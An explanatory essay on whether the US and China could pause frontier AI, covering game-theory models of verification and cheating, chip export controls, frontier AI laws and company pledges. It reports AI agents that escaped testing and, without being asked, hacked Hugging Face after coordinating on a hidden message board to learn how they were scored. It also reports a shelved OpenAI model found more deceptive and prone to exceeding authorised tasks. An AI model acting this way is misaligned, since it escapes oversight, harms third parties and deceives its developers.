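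Both governments have to see the danger in roughly the same way. If Beijing believed the second table and Washington the first, Washington would cheat when it could, and Beijing, expecting this, would race. Accidents may bring their beliefs closer. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development after unreleased models had escaped from test environments and attempted cyberattacks. But an accident can also persuade a government that it needs the strongest AI for its own defence.

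### Why openness can be dangerous

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a different obstacle, which can block a deal even when both sides would gain from it. They ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, when building up their forces at the same rate costs both a great deal of money and often leaves the balance of power unchanged.

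Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal is possible only if inspection can reveal enough to show that a state is complying, without revealing so much that the other side could use the information to attack or overtake it. They find this tension in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their estimate, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all the arming in the world over two centuries.

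Iraq is the clearest example. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s although it had already destroyed most of its banned weapons. It feared, with reason, that the United States would use the inspections to prepare an attack. American intelligence used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those services' buildings. Outsiders took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

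An AI agreement would create similar risks. A rival could use a list of data centres, with their power supplies and cooling plants, to choose what to bomb. An audit could show the follower how the leader's methods work, or show the leader how weak the follower is. Agreements are still possible under Coe and Vaynman's argument. The covers on missile warheads in New START let inspectors count the warheads without learning their design, and the sealed rooms and fingerprints that engineers are now developing for data centres have the same purpose. If the argument is right, better tools of this kind would make governments more willing to sign, as well as making inspections more accurate.

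### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan's model adds time to the prisoner's dilemma. It has a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close. If its own research runs at a constant speed,

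catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is how much faster diffusion is than the follower's own research when the leader stops. If δ is 13 per cent and u is 3.9, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

The 12 months is an assumption. Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion they implied. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

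If both countries pause, the gap between their AI models stays the same, but they keep adding chips, which they can use to serve customers. Under the model's assumptions, compute doubles every six months and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause therefore catches up faster than one that cheats at the beginning, which gives the leader less time to discover the breach and restart before the follower overtakes it.

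The deterrence condition p × L > G gives the detection rate that the leader needs. A cheater who succeeds gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, a gain of 0.7. One who is caught in time returns to an open race worth 1.0, which is 2.2 less than successful cheating would have brought. The chance of timely detection must therefore be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or 32 per cent. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, and faster inspection costs more. The third column of the table shows the longest average time to detection that would still deter cheating.

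| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Longest average time to detection (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The break-even point is month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. An outsider comparing the two countries' models would still see the original six-month gap.

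If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring cost at least 74 per cent more, neither country would accept the agreement even at the start. Even when the agreement is worth keeping, both countries racing remains a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

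### How much depends on the assumptions?

Month 18.9 is not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost and the risks in the payoff table are also illustrative. Changing a single assumption can move the date a long way.

| Change | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
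| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion provides 41 per cent of the follower's progress, not 81 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The leader expects 60 per cent of control in a race, not 50 | 2.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |

Some of the assumptions look too optimistic for a deal with China. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only about two months behind the best public closed model. Counting unreleased American models, the real lag might be three months. Even then, the formula gives a catch-up time of about four to six months, depending on how much of China's progress comes from diffusion, and the agreement needs 6.9 months. At half the monitoring cost, it needs only about 3.5 months, so it could at least begin.

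The model also sets the follower's own research equal to what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its compute. This is probably too low for China, which has large data centres and companies that publish important methods. A stronger follower would shorten the agreement further.

The assumption that compute doubles every six months may be too pessimistic. That would be fourfold growth in a year, whereas Epoch AI found that the world's raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The parties could also agree to stop adding chips. In the model, that would keep the follower's catch-up time at a year or more, and the agreement could last for the whole pause. In practice, better training methods would still shorten the catch-up time, and customers would object to a freeze on chips much sooner than to a pause in training.

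The model's monitoring cost covers inspectors and equipment but not the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that monitoring exposes secrets. If that danger made monitoring seem 74 per cent more costly to either government, no agreement could start under the baseline assumptions. This may be the model's most important omission, because a government could well care more about hiding the location of its military data centres than about the inspectors' salaries.

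The model's conclusion also depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the paused leader, the leader reaches the model's final level of AI first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain no decisive advantage by cheating. A short lead matters if a country can use it to do something with lasting effects, such as a crippling cyberattack.

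The general result is more reliable than the date. As long as research capacity grows during a pause, a cheater needs less and less time to break out, so an inspection system that is good enough in the first year may not be by the third. Negotiators could write stricter detection targets for later years into the agreement, or plan to end the pause sooner.

### Restarting as a punishment

The simplest way to punish a cheater is for the other side to start racing again, which needs no court or international body. The threat is credible in the first payoff table, because a country that discovers its rival racing gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting.

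But if both countries paused because racing might kill everyone, restarting as a punishment also endangers the country that restarts. The payoff table assumes milder risks than Gan's own simulation, in which a full-speed race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the table used that figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating.

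In the simulation, safety research continues during the pause and makes a restart less dangerous. The threat to restart if the other side cheats therefore becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. The parties would need some other deterrent for the first six months. If a race carries a lower risk, of 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only a few days at the baseline monitoring cost. A country could also respond in smaller steps, for example by resuming training only up to the level the cheater had reached, but the model does not include this option.

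### Threatening to throttle China

Salib argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual agreement. The obvious way to do this is to restrict chip sales, since American rules already limit what China can buy.

Gan's figures support the point about second place. The agreement lasts until month 25.7 if the follower expects 55 per cent of control in a race, but only until month 10.8 if it expects 45 per cent, because it then has less to gain from cooperating. Throttling makes an open race worth less to China. If it reduced China's payoff from racing from 1.0 to 0.8 and changed nothing else, the agreement would last about three months longer.

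The main objection is that Washington has already used much of this threat. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 it tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The most advanced chip China may buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own chips. Each new restriction gives them another reason to do so, and China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need.

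A supporter can reply that the United States can also bargain by offering to lift an existing restriction, and Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. But more chips would help China catch up faster if it later decided to cheat. The United States could reduce this danger by supplying chips only to data centres that inspectors monitor, which would also give China a reason to let the inspectors in.

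### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that does not need a treaty. If one country tries to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals can sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and secret cyberattacks on training runs, then disrupt power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. The three writers call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the great powers.

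Critics doubt that a government would know when to attack. It might see a large data centre from space without knowing whether a dangerous model was being trained there or had already been copied elsewhere. It would then have to choose between attacking on suspicion, which could start a war over a commercial product, and waiting for proof, which could come too late. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because each side only has to recognise that it has been attacked.

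Defenders of the idea reply that uncertainty deters too. No government wants to invest $50 billion in a site that a rival might wreck, and intelligence agencies already carry out most of the early forms of sabotage. With the threat in place, the parties also depend less on each other's promises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest ways to reduce the danger, such as building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance what would provoke an attack.

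The nuclear record suggests that sabotage can delay a programme without ending it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A year's delay might matter more in AI, because the technology develops quickly. But governments that fear sabotage will build smaller, hidden or better protected sites, which are also harder to inspect. They will also be reluctant to give inspectors a list of their data centres. The threat of sabotage therefore makes an agreement harder to verify, unless it applies only to countries that stay outside the agreement.

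### An eleven-year plan

Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) propose a longer timetable in Plan A. Washington and Beijing make a deal in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters. Research is open to both sides.

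An obvious objection to Plan A is that its five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Plan A would also narrow the gap between the two countries, because the follower could study the leader's research, and agreements in the model fail sooner between equals. If a 12-month lead is decisive, an agreement between two equally advanced countries lasts until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement cannot start. The timetable also looks late, since AI has been improving very quickly in 2026 and may reach the level of top experts well before 2035.

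The best reply is that the plan leaves six years to prepare. By 2035 inspectors would know where most chips were, and engineers could have made monitoring much cheaper. Open research would make a secret breakthrough harder to keep, and shared safety research would make cooperation more valuable. Governments could also cap the known stock of chips, which would slow or stop the clock. All this depends on governments signing an agreement several years before its main benefits arrive, which they have rarely done with a technology they were racing to develop.

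The benefit of such a pause also depends on whether the first country to reach the final level can then protect everyone. If it can, a two-year mutual pause in Gan's simulation cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 7 per cent. If the second country's system remains dangerous, the pause cuts the chance only from 99 per cent to 79 per cent. Plan A would need safety work good enough for both countries' systems, whichever finished first.

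### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are still far from negotiating any of these plans. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism.

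Xi visited Washington later that month. On 24 September, before their talks, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi publicly urged safeguards while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The summit produced two commitments, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. The countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither commitment limits AI training or allows data centre inspections.

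Four days after the summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports. This rejects the kind of cooperation that a slowdown would need. It does not formally contradict the September agreement, since two countries can report accidents without making common rules.

China says it wants to keep talking with the United States, and that the United Nations should be the main place for making global rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that when a reporter asked in November about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains, the foreign ministry's spokesperson replied that countries should not divide AI along ideological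 lines or form exclusive groups. These positions suit a country that is slightly behind, because it would gain from easier access to technology and from rules that restrained the leader. They may also be sincere. But China did not offer in either statement to limit its AI training or admit inspectors.

Some people in China expect the dialogue to deal with practical questions. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, says the two sides first need to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report one. Bessent had a similar but more modest agenda, expecting the countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation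 and competition* (2026).

An incident channel could be useful even though it verifies nothing. If the governments learned about each other's accidents, they might agree more about the danger, which would help turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with communication. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on long-range missiles nine years later. But each government would have to report even accidents that embarrassed its companies or revealed how advanced their models were.

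Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what these were, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he would not allow strong regulation. Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but outsiders would find it very hard to check whether an officer had made a decision or just approved a computer's choice. AsiaOne also quotes Bessent's view that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

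It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation there as the November round. But on 24 November, five days after that meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by 5 December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

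## Have existing rules and pledges slowed AI?

The United States and China have no agreement to slow AI, but the US government has tried unilaterally since 2022 to slow China's AI development, and some American companies say they are slowing their own. These efforts can delay a new capability or only its public release, though some rules delay neither and just add paperwork. A company that holds back a finished model can still use it internally, including to build the next one, so capabilities keep advancing.

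### American chip controls

The chip controls are the best test because they take away something developers need. The US government's first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers and chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

Nvidia soon designed a chip it could still sell to China, the H800. Gregory Allen, a Washington policy analyst, described it to Congress in 2025 as a degraded version of the H100. It did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on H800s. The final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Allen pointed out that this figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments and all the training that came afterwards, though many commentators took it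 as proof that the controls had failed. Nvidia had sold the H800 legally until Washington banned it in October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence that the first rule was too loose than that a strict one could not work.

The rules have changed direction several times since. In November 2023 the government began to require licences for sales to companies with headquarters in China, even if they operated elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security had to clarify this point in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026). In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that system.

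The United States then partly relaxed its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license Nvidia's H200 for China, and they began to consider each application separately. To qualify for a license, the applicant had to have an independent laboratory test every shipment before it left the United States and had to list any remote users from China and seven other places. Nvidia could send China no more than half as much H200 computing power as it sold to American customers.

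### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips without a licence. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The trade through Malaysia that Epoch AI identified would be about as large.

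Renting chips was simpler because the export rules governed who received a chip, and a Chinese company that used one over the internet never received it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the company had evaded US chip controls, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* reports that the Commerce Department was investigating this, and that officials also accused Moonshot of distilling the model from Anthropic's Fable 5. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the distillation charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson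 Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict the renting of computing power by companies from China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the rule does this by controlling chip exports. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in those countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the "significant" level have until 17 February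 2027 to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many would take five months to match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and about 52 years to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Chinese companies can therefore rent enough computing power under the rule to experiment and to serve some customers, but far too little to train a frontier model.

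A customer might rent slightly less than the limit at each of ten data centres. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share work, so training one model across all ten would probably break the rule. But someone would have to notice, and the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows.

### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

The Business Times quotes people familiar with Moonshot as saying that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

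A longer interval between releases matters because a model falls further behind while its developer prepares the next one. If Moonshot released a model every six months and each started two months behind the best public closed model, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, its best model would be five months behind on average and eight just before the next release. With a year between releases, it would be eight months behind on average and 14 at most. This assumes that each new model still starts two months behind, which is optimistic for a company that has lost much of its computing power. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

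This rule has produced more direct evidence of slower capability gains than any other existing rule, but the evidence is thin. It comes from anonymous sources speaking a week after the rule took effect. Moonshot's figure is a forecast of what would happen if it lost everything, and Washington may grant some licences. A company may also exaggerate its difficulties to excuse a late model or get help from Beijing. American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so outsiders cannot easily separate the effect of those defences from the effect of the rule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the two as a combined pressure.

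The record before November is less impressive. After four years of controls, Chinese open-weight models still trailed American ones by only two to four months. The controls may still have had some effect, since without them China might have caught up or taken the lead. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But the controls did not stop China from getting near-frontier models, and because many of those models are open-weight, people elsewhere can get them too.

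### Do the controls backfire?

Critics of the chip curbs argue that Chinese developers learned to do more with less because chips were scarce. Alvin Graylin, a former technology executive in China, told DW that the curbs had forced them to be "more creative and efficient". In late November, for example, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and said that a new design let it perform as well as models with two to three trillion.

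Greater efficiency does not make up for a shortage of chips, though, because when a Chinese company publishes a better method, American companies can use it too, on many more chips. Efficiency helps a company keep its place only if its rivals cannot copy the improvement or do not need it. But the critics have identified a real problem for everyone outside the race, since methods invented to get around the controls also make it cheaper for small groups to train and run capable models.

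The other objection is that controls create customers for Chinese chipmakers. China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the 2022 controls, but the controls guaranteed that effort a market. Bessent's remark about China's few orders for the H200 fits this view. The controls could easily slow China for several years while also shortening the time they stay effective.

Even if the controls slow China, they may not slow AI as a whole, because other customers can rent the chips that Chinese companies cannot. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent, to $7.19 an hour, in the weeks around the new rule. The drop may also reflect the wider slump in AI shares. But if American developers take over the chips, the controls will have shifted computing power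 from the followers to the leaders, and the frontier could advance slightly faster. Supporters can reply that a longer lead lets American companies slow down without being overtaken, though this helps only if the companies do slow down.

### What the laws require

The EU, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. The table compares their main requirements with those of an American executive order from June 2026.

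| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and others the Commission designates | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Commission can restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue |
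| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | None, but fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | None, but fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
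| June 2026 executive order | Developers that volunteer | Let the government review frontier models | None |

None of these can stop a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous. The EU law comes closest, since a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before training ends. But the law exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission's strongest powers apply to a model that already exists. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but officials cannot order a company to stop.

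Legislators in both states considered going further. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, even during training, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The original text of New York's bill would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban.

The remaining measures mostly involve publishing information. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic and its main rivals were publishing such documents before any law required it. Compliance costs very little compared with a training run, and there is no sign that these requirements have delayed a frontier model. They may still give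 governments some of the information needed for a later slowdown.

The federal order is less demanding. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists measures on cyber defence and classified tests of AI models. In September a group of campaigners asked President Trump, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier systems. They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. If the framework remains secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a review has ever delayed a model.

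Governments can sometimes stop the use of a model under laws written for other purposes. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023, and American export controls briefly cut users off from two Anthropic models in 2026. Neither action stopped anyone from training a stronger model. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already force American companies to pace frontier development, with "essentially no further preparation". The government has not tried, so nobody knows how the courts would respond.

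Several AI proposals are before Congress or on their way there. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a plan that would override state AI laws without setting up a new regulator. OpenAI prefers to write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach Khan (2026) calls "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to go further than both. In June he called for government power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), and by November he wanted that power to cover training and internal use as well as commercial releases.

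### Pledges from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published the best-known request for a pause. Its letter asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. No company is known to have stopped, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI that same month.

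Amodei (2026) still thinks the letter's proposal made little sense at the time. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could not have learned much from them about the dangers of later models. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A defender of the letter could answer that regulators and inspectors also needed time. The engineers now designing network taps and sealed rooms would have benefited from starting three years earlier.

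At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether its models had reached them.

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked for less than a pause. Its central sentence says that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), so the more than 1,000 signatories committed their employers to nothing. The statement was new because of who signed it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders and OpenAI's head of safety, and notes that Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company.

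That month an accident made the subject more urgent. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to such a board during months of training, and that the company discovered this only after the break-in.

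The damage was small, but Amodei gave the incident as one of two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives might be able to take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

Amodei's September plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators lasting access similar to what employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping export controls in place. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.

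By mid-October, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic on these terms. The company can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. Embedding evaluators lets outsiders check whether a company that promised to wait is doing so, which no earlier pledge had allowed, but it does not itself slow development. The evaluators also need the company's permission to be there, and a company under commercial pressure could end the arrangement.

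On 29 September Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the two-page document. Under the accord, each company that trains frontier models should monitor their abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

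The accord creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers mentions a limit on the speed of AI development. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord could lead to better audits, but these would not limit how fast a company trains its models.

### Six weeks or three days?

Anthropic made the first large concession on timing two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law on frontier AI and described what Anthropic would do in the meantime. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees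 from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment, and that current models remain available.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project's model puts the delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, though the group suspects the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

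The estimate is so small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is postponed. Staff can keep testing methods and improving data, and they can use the chips reserved for the run for other work. The model that starts training in January should therefore be better than the one that would have started in November, which makes up for most of the lost time. The estimate does not seem to include the transfer of 100 employees, which may slow Anthropic more than the postponement does. On the other hand, if a rival is ahead or close behind, Anthropic's restraint hardly changes when somebody first builds a dangerous system. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a six-week postponement may shrink a company's lead considerably without delaying dangerous AI worldwide by much.

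Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and this second measure may matter more. Lifland estimates that if developers followed such a rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, if the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small.

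A shorter wait before researchers can use each new model slows development more than a longer postponement of one training run, because the wait interrupts a feedback loop. Suppose each new model helps researchers build its successor in six months, but a rule bars them from using it for the first two. They work more slowly with the older model during those two months, so the successor arrives late and its own two-month wait starts late. These delays add up over the generations, whereas the delay from postponing one training run does not.

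It would be hard to check from outside a company whether it was following such a rule. Evaluators embedded in the company could look for breaches in its internal records, which is a good reason to put the evaluators in place first.

In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Shelving it was a sacrifice for a company in a close race, and it kept a less trustworthy model away from the public. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Epoch AI found that it roughly tied for the highest score on its capability index. Customers waited about a month, and progress at the frontier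 does not appear to have slowed.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

Sceptics suspect that AI companies ask for regulation because it would protect them from competition. Economists call this regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. A compulsory audit that cost $10 million a year would hardly affect Anthropic, which spent almost $10 billion on computing in one quarter, but could ruin a start-up that had raised $20 million.

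One reply is that the rules exempt small companies. Most of SB 53 applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly asks for fewer hurdles for companies not at the frontier. He also opposes some measures that an industry seeking protection would want. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that a company should remain liable for harm even if it complied with AI legislation.

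The suspicion is more reasonable for export controls and for action against distillation. Both hurt the Chinese developers whose cheap open-weight models compete with Anthropic's, and Amodei supports keeping the export controls. He may be right about them, but his support is weak evidence, and legislators should rely on people with less to gain when they estimate the benefits.

A rule on the pace of AI development could weaken or protect the leading companies, depending on its design. If it held back only the leaders, followers could catch up, which is the opposite of regulatory capture. If it froze every company's computing power at its present level, it would preserve today's ranking. The effect on a start-up would therefore depend heavily on whether the law limited the size of a training run or each company's share of the chips.

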